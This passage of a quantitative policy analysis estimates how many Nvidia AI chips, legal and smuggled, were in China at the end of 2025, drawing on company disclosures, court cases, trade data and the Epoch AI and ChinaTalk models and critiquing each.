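The 86,000 chips that Nvidia located were outside China, so none of them belong in an estimate of the chips China holds, even if Chinese companies used them all. People familiar with a related Chinese company told The Information that Megaspeed either kept its chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers or shipped them to China. Their account gives no basis for estimating how many were rented and how many were shipped.

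Renting chips is generally legal as long as neither their owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, so Megaspeed's ownership is important to prosecutors. New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees, who said that most of the directors were based in China. If Megaspeed is really a Chinese company, many of its purchases may have been illegal. The servers in Malaysia would still not be part of China's holding.

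An estimate of all the computing power available to Chinese companies should count the missing chips only once. An analyst who counted all 136,000 chips Megaspeed imported as available remotely, then added the missing 50,000 as smuggled, would get 186,000. If the missing chips did go to China, only 86,000 were left to rent abroad, so the correct total is 136,000.

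## Evidence from the companies and data centres that use the chips

Companies in China sometimes reveal which chips they use, in research papers, tenders and loan documents. Researchers can use these documents to count chips without knowing who sold them or how they crossed the border. But most of the documents cover only a few hundred or a few thousand chips, and some of the chips a Chinese company uses may be in another country.

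### DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek reported in its December 2024 paper on its V3 model that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The run took 2.788 million H800-hours, where one H800-hour is one chip working for an hour:

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days

To train V3, DeepSeek needed less than 2 percent of the about 116,000 H800s that Nvidia legally sold to China, so the training did not require smuggled chips.

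DeepSeek had at least 2,048 chips available, and possibly more, because a company can use other chips at the same time to test ideas or serve users. The paper's cost figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The number used for training also depends on how long DeepSeek was willing to wait, since 1,024 chips could in principle have done the same work in 113 days.

DeepSeek's later disclosures confirm that the number was a minimum. On one day in late February 2025, it used up to 278 servers with eight H800s each, or 2,224 chips, just to serve its models to users. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, also described a cluster of 10,000 A100s in a 2024 paper. None of these figures covers all the chips the two companies held.

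### Fifty thousand Hoppers and some Blackwells

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also gave a figure of about 50,000, but for Hopper chips of all kinds, roughly 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s:

10,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 × 0.15 = 24,500 H100e

SemiAnalysis's version implies about half as much computing power as Wang's. It also requires only 10,000 smuggled chips, whereas Wang's requires 50,000, more than a third of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. SemiAnalysis's version is more plausible, and Wang may have taken a figure for Hoppers to mean H100s. But neither Wang nor SemiAnalysis published documents that would let outsiders check the number.

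The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model with several thousand smuggled Blackwells. According to its sources, smugglers had installed the servers in data centres abroad, waited for them to pass inspection, then taken them apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this. If "several thousand" means 2,000 to 5,000, the chips would equal 5,000 to 12,500 H100e, at most 2 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, which were probably in Inner Mongolia.

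Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. This is evidence that Chinese developers used Blackwells, but it doesn't show that the chips are in China, because the developers could have rented them abroad, for example in Malaysia.

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of having "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and, separately, of having "accessed GB300s in Thailand" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Only the acquired servers could count towards China's holding, and the quoted statement doesn't include their number or location.

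### Plans, purchases and installed chips

Tenders, filings and sightings differ in how close they come to proving that a chip is in China:

| Evidence | Chips | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked buyers, 2024 | No count | Purchases |
| Data centres in western China, July 2025 | More than 115,000 | A plan |
| China Telecom's network, October 2026 | 32 | Chips connected to a Chinese network, location unknown |
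| Financing documents naming Moonshot, November 2026 | 256, if each server has eight | A purchase and a rental, in disputed documents |
| Shanghai data centre, November 2026 | No total | Installed chips, according to Bloomberg |

In an investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS (2024) searched more than 100,000 public procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated organizations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips since October 2022. Some were on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations subject to special export restrictions, because they supported China's military modernization. Others were large universities or research laboratories.

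These documents are good evidence that sensitive buyers could get the chips, but poor evidence of how many reached China, because a laboratory would count as one buyer whether it bought four chips or 400. C4ADS also found trade records for a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted chips, and that sent similar hardware to Beijing. These records are closer to evidence of delivery, though the hardware sent to Beijing may not have been the same machines.

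The largest number in the table is the weakest evidence. Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts, according to the business news site Quartz. That is about 3,200 chips per site, and at $35,000 each, the chips would cost about $4 billion in total.

After Bloomberg found the plans, people familiar with US investigations told it that they knew of some banned chips in China, but far fewer than 115,000. They also doubted that any smuggling network could deliver that many to one region. Two officials from the Biden administration estimated that China had about 25,000 banned chips in total.

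The estimate of 25,000 now looks too low. The Supermicro servers allegedly sent to China in spring 2025 would alone have held about 16,300 chips. Shipments that large also weaken the argument that smugglers could not have supplied the sites. But nobody has shown that the 115,000 chips arrived. A developer may name the best chips in an application for land or funding, then install Chinese ones. An estimate of total smuggling should already include any of the Nvidia chips that did arrive, so adding the 115,000 to it would count those chips twice.

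The evidence from China Telecom's network is more direct, but it covers few chips. Liu reports in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300s through monitoring systems linked to the state-owned company's network. That would be four ordinary servers, or about 80 H100e.

Lava detected 32 Nvidia chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom but could not determine where they were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. They may not have been in China, because machines abroad can be connected to a Chinese company's network. It is also unclear what share of the network Lava could see, so the count cannot be used to estimate a national total.

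The Shanghai case is the best evidence that the chips were installed, because it identifies a site. Two Chinese companies installed Blackwells at a huge data centre linked to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, according to Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026), which summarized a Bloomberg investigation. Bonifacic's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (2026) reports that Bloomberg traced one rack of GB300s to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. A standard GB300 rack holds 72 chips, or about 180 H100e. The number of other Blackwells at the site can't be estimated from the building's size, since the rest of the space could hold other companies' equipment or Chinese chips.

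Data centre capacity can also show that chips are probably not where a buyer says they are. In the Supermicro case, a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. Grunewald notes that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. OBON was therefore unlikely to be running them all in Thailand, though this doesn't show how many went to China.

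### The servers Moonshot says it didn't rent

*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 Supermicro servers with B300s for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), according to financing documents seen by Bloomberg. The servers are in Qingyang, a city in western China. At eight chips each, they would hold 256 B300s, or 640 H100e. The figure of 32 B300s in China Telecom's network counts chips, not servers.

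The servers belong to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a distributor of DJI drones. Lingmeixin bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the documents don't show where that company got them. To pay for them, Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank, using the servers and the rental contract as security.

Moonshot disputes the documents, denies any business relationship with Lingmeixin, and says it neither took part in nor approved the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Nvidia and Supermicro said they don't do business with the companies involved.

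The dispute matters more for deciding whether Moonshot broke any rules than for counting chips. If Lingmeixin owns the servers and they are in Qingyang, they count towards China's total whoever rents them. The loan is some evidence that the servers exist, because a bank has good reason to check its collateral. But a borrower willing to invent a famous customer might also exaggerate how much equipment it has, and Bloomberg's reporting on the documents doesn't include a site inspection.

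The loan also gives a rough idea of the price. It comes to 6.25 million yuan per server, or about $117,000 per chip, and banks usually lend less than the full value of equipment. Dividing the loan by $35,000, a typical price for an H100 in a server, would give about 860 chips instead of 256. Treating the $64.8 million rental fee as a purchase price would give about 1,850.

### Working back from the use of AI

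ChinaTalk has also estimated China's computing power from the work its AI systems do. The calculation, by Nick Corvino, covers both training and inference (running trained models).

Corvino estimates how many H100e would have to run continuously to handle inference for each use of AI in China. Companies that build AI models into their own software need about 50,000 H100e, recommendation systems on apps such as Douyin about 30,000, and miscellaneous uses, including surveillance and military ones, about 45,000. The total for all uses, including those not listed here, is 237,000.

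The estimate for companies shows how indirect the method is. OpenAI disclosed that about 200 organizations had each used more than a trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and that about 9,000 had used more than 10 billion. Corvino treats these minimums as annual use and assumes that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour:

(200 × 1 trillion + 9,000 × 10 billion) ÷ 0.8 million ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 41,000 H100e

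He then adds a rough allowance for OpenAI's American competitors and assumes that Chinese companies use 40 percent as much as American ones. He considers anything from 20,000 to 70,000 H100e possible for China.

He estimates that China's 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100e, assuming each uses 1,000 tokens per day. At the processing rate he uses for companies, they would need almost 16,000. The lower figure could still be right if casual users get much smaller models, but this part of the estimate varies about sixteenfold depending on the model assumed.

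Corvino assumes that chips serving users are busy 55 percent of the time. At that rate, the 237,000 H100e of continuous work requires about 431,000 H100e of installed chips.

For training, he starts from DeepSeek V3's 2.788 million H800-hours and multiplies by 1.5, because he suspects that Chinese developers understate the computing power they use. He then estimates how much training large companies, smaller developers and state bodies do in a year. The total is 298 million H100e-hours, equivalent to about 71 V3 runs at the adjusted size. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent utilization, each chip provides 2,336 hours:

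298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e

China's legally bought H800s alone amount to about 116,000 H100e. The training estimate is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, although Corvino expects developers to train on both H800s and smuggled Blackwells.

Inference and training together require about 558,000 H100e, which Corvino calls a minimum. He then assumes that only 20 percent of the chips China has bought are in use at any given moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 20 percent gives 2.8 million H100e, nearly the same as ChinaTalk's separate count of supply.

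### What one percentage point changes

The last division has more influence on the result than any other step. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible and says that each percentage point changes the answer by about 186,000 H100e. That is the average over the whole range, and the effect is much larger at the low end:

| Share of all chips working | Implied total | Effect of adding one percentage point |
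|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million H100e | −507,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 million H100e | −133,000 |
| 30% | 1.9 million H100e | −60,000 |

There is little evidence for choosing among these percentages. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025 年)* (2025), a report from a Chinese state research institute, says that the use of AI data centres varies widely and that those built by local governments or state-owned investors could be more useful. This supports the idea that many chips are idle but doesn't establish a national average.

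The calculation also seems to count some idle chips twice. The 558,000 H100e already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips waiting for the next run. If 20 percent is the share of all chips working at a given moment, the number to divide is the computing power in use at that moment. That is 237,000 H100e for inference plus an average of about 34,000 for training:

271,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.36 million H100e

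This is about half of the published result. Corvino's division would be correct if he defined the 20 percent as the share of purchased chips that companies had installed and made available for work, but he doesn't.

Chinese-made chips and chips rented abroad meet some of China's demand for computing power, so even a perfect estimate of that demand would not show how many Nvidia chips are in China. In ChinaTalk's supply estimate, they provide about 1.9 million H100e. Subtracting this from the demand estimate leaves about 3.7 million H100e for Nvidia chips in China at 10 percent utilization, 860,000 at 20 percent and none at 30 percent. The method can test whether an estimate of China's total computing power is reasonable, but it is far too imprecise to test an estimate of smuggling.

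### The official 1,590,000 petaflops

The Chinese government publishes its own figure for the country's "intelligent computing" capacity, meaning computing power for AI. In January 2026, Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry, announced that it had reached 1,590 exaflops in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). An exaflop is a million trillion operations per second.

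The official publication with the figure is the Digital China Development Report for 2025, released by the National Data Administration on 8 June 2026. It gives 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 and specifies 16-bit arithmetic, as reported by Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*. An H100 performs about 0.989 petaflops at 16 bits:

1,590,000 ÷ 0.989 ≈ 1.61 million H100e

Nvidia's A100, H100 and H20 all compute twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so for these chips the conversion gives the same result as the usual 8-bit definition of an H100e. If the official figure referred to 8-bit arithmetic, it would equal only about 800,000 H100e.

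Earlier official figures use a different precision. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) put China's total computing power, including ordinary computing, at 280 exaflops in 32-bit arithmetic. Intelligent computing made up 90 exaflops of that, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Much of the apparent growth in 2025, almost eighteenfold from 90 to 1,590 exaflops, could come from the change of precision, because an A100 can do 16 times as many 16-bit operations as standard 32-bit ones.

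Growth within 2025 is also suspiciously fast. The industry ministry reported 788 exaflops at the end of June, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). If that was also a 16-bit figure, China added about 811,000 H100e in six months. That is nearly as much as ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese-made AI chips sold to date, and legal Nvidia sales in those months were negligible. Data centres may have switched on chips they had bought earlier, but it is more likely that officials also began counting facilities they had previously missed.

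Officials could not observe all of this capacity directly. According to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025), the national monitoring system covered 857,000 petaflops in December 2025, or 54 percent of the year-end total. CGTN (2026) reported that the system had connected 1.37 million of 1.88 million petaflops by the end of March 2026. It is unclear how officials counted the rest.

It is also unclear which chips the figure includes. The government hasn't published a breakdown by manufacturer, so Nvidia's share is unknown. The figure may include weaker graphics cards that ChinaTalk leaves out, and it may miss data centres whose owners don't want to report smuggled chips. The National Data Administration also counted 42 clusters of at least 10,000 accelerators each, or at least 420,000 in total, but these could be Nvidia A100s, Huawei Ascends or other chips.

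If the official total covers every AI chip in China, it can still be used to estimate Nvidia's share roughly. Subtracting ChinaTalk's estimate of 904,000 H100e for Chinese-made chips leaves about 700,000 H100e for foreign chips, almost all of them Nvidia's. ChinaTalk's range for Chinese-made chips is 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, which leaves between about 500,000 and 1.05 million. ChinaTalk's estimate of roughly 900,000 H100e for Nvidia chips in China falls within that range, but so would an estimate that assumed very little smuggling.

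## The combined estimates of 2026

In April 2026, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI each published an estimate of all the chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025, based on press reports and court cases. ChinaTalk's median is 452,000 H100e and Epoch AI's is 663,000. Chinese customers had legally bought about 441,000 H100e of Nvidia chips by then, so by either estimate smugglers supplied at least half the computing power of China's Nvidia stock. Both estimates depend heavily on assumptions about undetected smuggling.

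### ChinaTalk's sum of two years

ChinaTalk starts its count in 2024 because Chinese buyers could get powerful Nvidia chips legally until late 2023. For 2024, it uses Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of about 140,000 chips. For 2025, it runs its own simulation, which accounts for the faster Blackwell chips and extra demand after the H20 restriction.

140,000 + 312,000 = 452,000 H100e

The first number is a count of chips, and ChinaTalk treats each one as a full H100e, assuming that smugglers mostly brought in H100s and H200s. Because Grunewald and Fist's model also includes many A100s, their median converts to about 103,000 H100e. Using that figure would lower ChinaTalk's total to 415,000, a small change relative to the estimate's range of 193,500 to 1.35 million.

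The Supermicro charges had a larger effect, raising ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. This revision makes sense if the earlier version had allowed for too little large-scale smuggling, which is plausible because the version it built on was based mainly on small sellers. If it had already assumed that several schemes as large as the Supermicro one were still hidden, the charges would only have moved some chips from the hidden part of the total to the known part.

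### Counting the same chips twice on purpose

Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One counts chips diverted from their declared buyer or destination outside China, and the other counts chips resold to users inside China. Every smuggled chip goes through both steps. If 100 chips leave a Malaysian data centre and a broker sells them in Shenzhen, a complete count at either step would include the same 100 chips. Adding the two estimates would therefore count those chips twice.

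The diversion-side estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The resale-side estimate is about 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two into its published estimate of 663,000, with an interval of 294,000 to 1.59 million.

### From alleged cases to a total

The diversion side starts from Epoch AI's table of known cases, which adds up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI first allows for the possibility that some of these chips never reached China. It counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers, and anything from none to all of the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites. With the midpoint of each range, the known cases shrink by a third:

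106,000 (Supermicro) + 55,500 (Megaspeed) + 28,000 (all others) ≈ 190,000 H100e

It then assumes that reporting is about 80 percent accurate, which leaves 152,000. Finally it divides by the detection rate, the assumed share of all smuggling that has become publicly known. If a quarter is known, the total is four times the known amount:

152,000 ÷ 0.25 = 608,000 H100e

This is about 15 percent above the published median of 530,000, which is close enough to show what drives the result.

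| Detection rate | Total from all 282,000 alleged H100e | Total from the 152,000 left after discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.82 million | 1.52 million |
| 25% | 1.13 million | 608,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 253,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 190,000 |

The discounts roughly halve the estimate, while the choice between 10 and 60 percent changes it sixfold. More precise court documents would help in setting the discounts, but they would be of little use in estimating how many other schemes there were.

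### Sixty or eighty percent

Epoch AI's report gives the 90% interval for the detection rate as 10 to 80 percent in its main text but as 10 to 60 percent in a note. The published numbers give conflicting evidence about which interval the simulation used.

The note gives a median detection rate of 24.5 percent, which is the geometric mean of 10 and 60 and therefore the median of a lognormal distribution over that range. A range of 10 to 80 percent would have a median of 28 percent, but it fits the results better. The top of the published interval for diversion is 8.9 times the bottom. If the Supermicro and Megaspeed amounts are uniformly distributed over their ranges, that ratio would be about 7 with detection rates of 10 to 60 percent and about 9 with rates of 10 to 80 percent. A median rate of 28 percent would also lower the hand calculation to 537,000, almost exactly the published median.

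The simulation therefore probably used 80 percent. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the estimate, because the high end depends on the 10 percent figure, which is the same in both versions.

### Tax evasion, fraud and chips

The median of about 25 percent is based partly on an analogy. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud, crimes it considers more similar to chip smuggling than drug smuggling is. Its main argument is that detecting a smuggler is easier than intercepting a shipment. If customs officers catch only one of a smuggler's ten shipments, they may still learn about the other nine from the smuggler's invoices.

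That argument is sound, and the Supermicro case fits it. The analogy with taxes is weaker. A tax authority can audit a random sample of returns to find out how much evasion it normally misses, but nobody has audited a random sample of Nvidia's customers. Tax authorities also routinely get reports from employers and banks, and there is no such report for a server that leaves Thailand for China in an unmarked box.

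A detection rate also depends on whether it counts cases or quantities. Suppose there are ten smuggling schemes, one with 100,000 chips and nine with 1,000 each, and investigators find only the largest. They have detected 10 percent of the schemes but 92 percent of the chips. The correct rate for the model is the share of chips. Because large schemes are easier to find, a rate borrowed from studies that count offenders could be much too low, which would make the estimate of smuggling much too high.

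The rate also depends on who is looking and how. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced in trade records contained roughly 400 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. Most of what is known comes from a few criminal investigations and one audit.

If the detection rate stays fixed, each new smuggling case raises the estimated total. Adding the 8,500 H100s that Earthmade allegedly smuggled, for example, would raise it by about 27,000, assuming 80 percent accuracy and 25 percent detection. But the model had already assumed that three quarters of smuggling was hidden, and that share presumably included Earthmade's chips. It is usually better to raise the detection rate and leave the total roughly unchanged.

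### Two schemes, nine tenths of the total

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100e, although Grunewald and Fist had put the probability of large cloud fronts in 2024 at only 20 percent. Much of the evidence in the two cases concerns 2025, so it doesn't strictly contradict their figure, but it makes small sellers a poor basis for estimating the whole trade.

The diversion estimate is also fragile because it relies on two cases. If none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, as the company maintains, the hand calculation at a 25 percent detection rate gives about 430,000 H100e. If all of them did, it gives about 780,000. Nvidia could therefore change this half of the model by 350,000 H100e by publishing its count of Megaspeed's servers.

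Using the same detection rate for large and small schemes hides another uncertainty. After the discounts, the two large cases come to about 129,000 H100e and all the others to 22,000. If investigators have found half of the large-scale trade but only 5 percent of the small-scale trade, the total is 706,000:

129,000 ÷ 0.50 + 22,400 ÷ 0.05 = 706,000 H100e

If they have found a quarter of the small-scale trade, it is only 348,000. Small schemes contribute little to the known cases but could account for most of what is unknown.

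### What Epoch AI changed on the resale side

The resale part of the estimate starts with Grunewald and Fist's inputs for about 75 small sellers in 2024, which give 118,000 chips a year. Those inputs include a weakly supported midpoint for sales per seller.

Epoch AI changed how sales vary between sellers. In the CNAS model, each run of the simulation picks one average volume and applies it to all 75 sellers, so they are all tiny in some runs and all huge in others. Epoch AI lets sellers differ within a run, while a shared random factor makes the whole market larger or smaller. Most runs then include a few very large sellers, which raises the typical total. If sellers varied independently, the same inputs would give about 203,000 chips a year instead of 118,000, with much less spread. Epoch AI's version lies between these extremes and is more realistic than either.

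Epoch AI's resale estimate also adds chips that Chinese users import without a broker. Epoch AI assumes that brokers handle 82 percent of the trade, with a 90 percent interval from 57 to 96 percent, partly because every known diversion case involved middlemen. But it acknowledges that journalists have more trouble finding schemes that companies run for themselves. If brokers handled only 57 percent, the resale estimate would be 44 percent higher.

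There was less reporting on the number of sellers in 2025, so the model uses a wider range of 20 to 200. For the months of the H20 restriction, it also raises the upper limit on sales per seller to an annual rate of 40,000 chips. The higher limit allows for Gate of the Era, which reportedly sold chips at a rate of about 38,400 a year.

Epoch AI then adjusts the uncertainty for 2025 to match the relative spread for 2024. Its quarterly figures for 2024 are also assumptions. It divides the annual total in proportion to H100 production one quarter earlier, so the quarterly figures can't show when smuggling rose.

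### Averaging the two sides

Epoch AI combines the diversion and resale estimates by drawing a random result from each and averaging the two, with more weight on diversion. The published median is 663,000, which is closer to resale's 700,000 than to diversion's 530,000 despite the weighting, because both distributions have long upper tails that raise the average. For example, the simple average of draws of 400,000 and 2 million is 1.2 million, three times the smaller number.

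Epoch AI doesn't state the weights in its report. If the two draws are independent, weights of 60 and 40 percent give a median of about 660,000 and an interval from 290,000 to 1.5 million, very close to the published result.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one side is often paired with a low draw from the other. This narrowing is justified if the two sides are independent measurements of the same quantity. In that case, standard statistical methods would narrow the interval further, to roughly 270,000 to 1.3 million.

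The two sides are only partly independent. Five deals from press reports appear in both of Epoch AI's tables, but they total only 9,200 H100e. The $1 billion of sales that the Financial Times found may include servers from the Supermicro case. More importantly, both sides depend on the same assumption that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, and on the same researchers' judgement about how much remains hidden. An error in either would push both estimates in the same direction.

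A more cautious method is to treat the two sides as rival estimates and pick one at random in each run, choosing the diversion estimate 60 percent of the time. That gives a median of about 590,000 and an interval from 190,000 to 1.9 million. This range describes the evidence better than the published one, although the medians differ too little to matter much.

### How the estimates compare

The medians have risen with each new model, partly because each covers a longer period or faster chips.

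| Estimate | Period | Chips, median and 90% interval | H100e, median and 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two former Biden administration officials | Total by mid-2025 | 25,000 | none given |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
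| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.35 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 168,000 H100e higher than ChinaTalk's. A little over half of the gap arises because Epoch AI estimates more chips, and the rest because it assumes a larger share of them were B200s. Epoch AI puts that share at roughly half, while ChinaTalk's totals imply 1.44 H100e per chip, which would mean about 30 percent were B200s. The Financial Times described the B200 as widely available in China that year, which favours Epoch AI's assumption, but nobody has a representative sample of smuggled chips.

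Epoch AI notes that each median lies within the other estimates' intervals, which is to be expected with intervals this wide. The estimates also share a lot of material, since ChinaTalk uses Grunewald and Fist's result for 2024 and Epoch AI uses their method for resale. Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria all gave feedback on Epoch AI's report. The three models are therefore better understood as successive versions of one estimate than as independent estimates.

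### Evidence published since April

Neither organization appears to have revised its total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a list of its publications, still gave the April figures in late November. The main change came on 30 April, when Epoch AI added smuggled chips to the Chinese totals in its database of chip owners. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* had explained in April that those totals left them out. Grunewald's November article is the closest to an update. According to its subtitle, smuggled and rented chips together make up "almost half" of China's AI computing power, compared with 52 percent in ChinaTalk's figures. Grunewald's share could be lower simply because China has made more chips of its own since.

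Trade statistics provide a newer check. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have less reason to mislead Chinese customs than Malaysian customs, because China doesn't forbid the trade in restricted chips. Chinese import records may therefore include shipments missing from the exporting country's records.

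If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled Nvidia servers at Epoch AI's average of $31,250 per chip, it would equal about 102,000 chips, or 22 percent of the median estimate for all smuggling. If importers declared the higher prices that smuggled servers sell for in China, it could be half that many. Either number is plausible for one of the main smuggling routes. But importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they were sent, so a server assembled in Malaysia and shipped legally through Singapore could also create a gap. The gap may also include H20 servers, which were legal for most of the period, and machines with no AI chips.

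An estimate from October 2026, also based on customs data, is that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. In the April figures, legal imports, Chinese-made chips and Epoch AI's median for smuggling add up to about 2 million H100e out of roughly 20 million worldwide, which is also about 10 percent. Without the smuggled chips, China's share would be about 7 percent. The similar shares support a large smuggled stock only mildly, because the October estimate covers a later period in which both totals had grown.

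The most important new claim is still that Alice Huang's network reportedly moved 240,000 chips into China. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* describes them as mostly H100s and H200s, which suggests the total is near the low end of the possible range, about 240,000 H100e.

If none of these 240,000 chips were among Epoch AI's known cases, the known total would rise from 157,000 to 397,000 chips. That is 85 percent of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling, which would leave an implausibly small 15 percent undetected. Either the 240,000 chips overlap heavily with the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the true total is well above the median, or the 240,000 figure is wrong. Running that figure through the model at the original detection rate would be a mistake, because it would add about 770,000 H100e based on two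 anonymous sources.

Reporters have since found a small part of the hardware. The New York Times searched filings with China's central bank for servers that companies had pledged as collateral for loans, then looked up the servers' serial numbers on the manufacturers' websites. It traced nearly 400 servers to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui with ties to Huang and her family, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Blackwells. At eight chips per server, the full group would hold about 3,200 chips, or 3,500 H100e.

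That is just over 1 percent of 240,000. The search could find only servers used as loan collateral, so its count is a minimum for what these companies own. The result is good evidence that the network had restricted chips in China, but it gives almost no indication of whether the network had 10,000 or 240,000 of them.

### China's Nvidia stock at the end of 2025

Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips to the number bought legally gives a total of about 2.4 million Nvidia chips in China at the end of 2025, or 1.1 million H100e. Using ChinaTalk's median instead gives about 2.3 million chips, or 893,000 H100e.

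The smuggled share depends much more on the unit than on which estimate of smuggling is right. With Epoch AI's median estimate, it is 19 percent by number of chips and 60 percent by peak operations. The two figures differ because most of the legal chips are H20s, each of which counts as only a small fraction of an H100 equivalent (H100e).

Memory bandwidth is a better measure for running trained models. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, an A100 or A800 about 2, an H20 about 4, an H200 4.8 and a B200 about 8. By bandwidth, an H20 counts as 1.2 H100s and a B200 as 2.4. The H20's figure is eight times what it is by peak operations. For the smuggled chips, the table below uses each estimate's assumed mix of chips and counts half of the combined H100 and H200 total as H200s.

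| Unit | Legal | Smuggled, Epoch AI | Smuggled share | Smuggled, ChinaTalk | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.93 million | 466,000 | 19% | 378,000 | 16% |
| Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) | 2.09 million | about 720,000 | 26% | about 540,000 | 21% |
| Peak operations (H100e) | 441,000 | 663,000 | 60% | 452,000 | 51% |

Smuggled chips thus probably provide most of the capacity of China's Nvidia stock to train a large model, but only about a quarter of its capacity to serve users. Headlines that give a single smuggled share leave out this distinction. The share measured in each unit is also uncertain. At the two ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval, smuggled chips would make up 40 and 78 percent of the H100e total.

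Epoch AI describes its median as roughly a third of China's computing power, which is consistent with the 60 percent above. Its total also includes about 900,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips, which are not part of the Nvidia stock.

These totals include broken chips and the few that Chinese companies took abroad, but exclude the H200s that Nvidia sold under licence in 2026. Adding those 69,000 to 132,000 chips would raise the total by 6 to 15 percent, depending on the smuggling estimate used.

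### Two estimates of 2.8 million

ChinaTalk added up supply and estimated all the computing power available to China at 2.8 million H100e. The next day it published Nick Corvino's estimate of demand, also 2.8 million. The two researchers did not share their numbers until they had finished, and the supply article suggests that the match may mean they are on the right track. Corvino was more cautious, writing that they could both be "wrong in ways that happen to equalize".

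The match is mostly luck, because Corvino's result depends heavily on his assumption that 20 percent of chips are in use. He based that assumption on conversations and commonly proposed figures, and the evidence for 20 percent is no stronger than for 17 or 24.

Even if the match were meaningful, it would not confirm the number of smuggled chips. Nvidia chips in China make up less than a third of ChinaTalk's supply total, with Chinese-made chips and remote access accounting for nearly all the rest. The table shows how busy China's chips would have to be for Corvino's minimum of 558,000 H100e to agree with different amounts of smuggling:

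| Smuggled chips | Total supply | Share in use needed for a match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.39 million H100e | 23% |
| 452,000 H100e (ChinaTalk's median) | 2.85 million H100e | 20% |
| 663,000 H100e (Epoch AI's median) | 3.06 million H100e | 18% |
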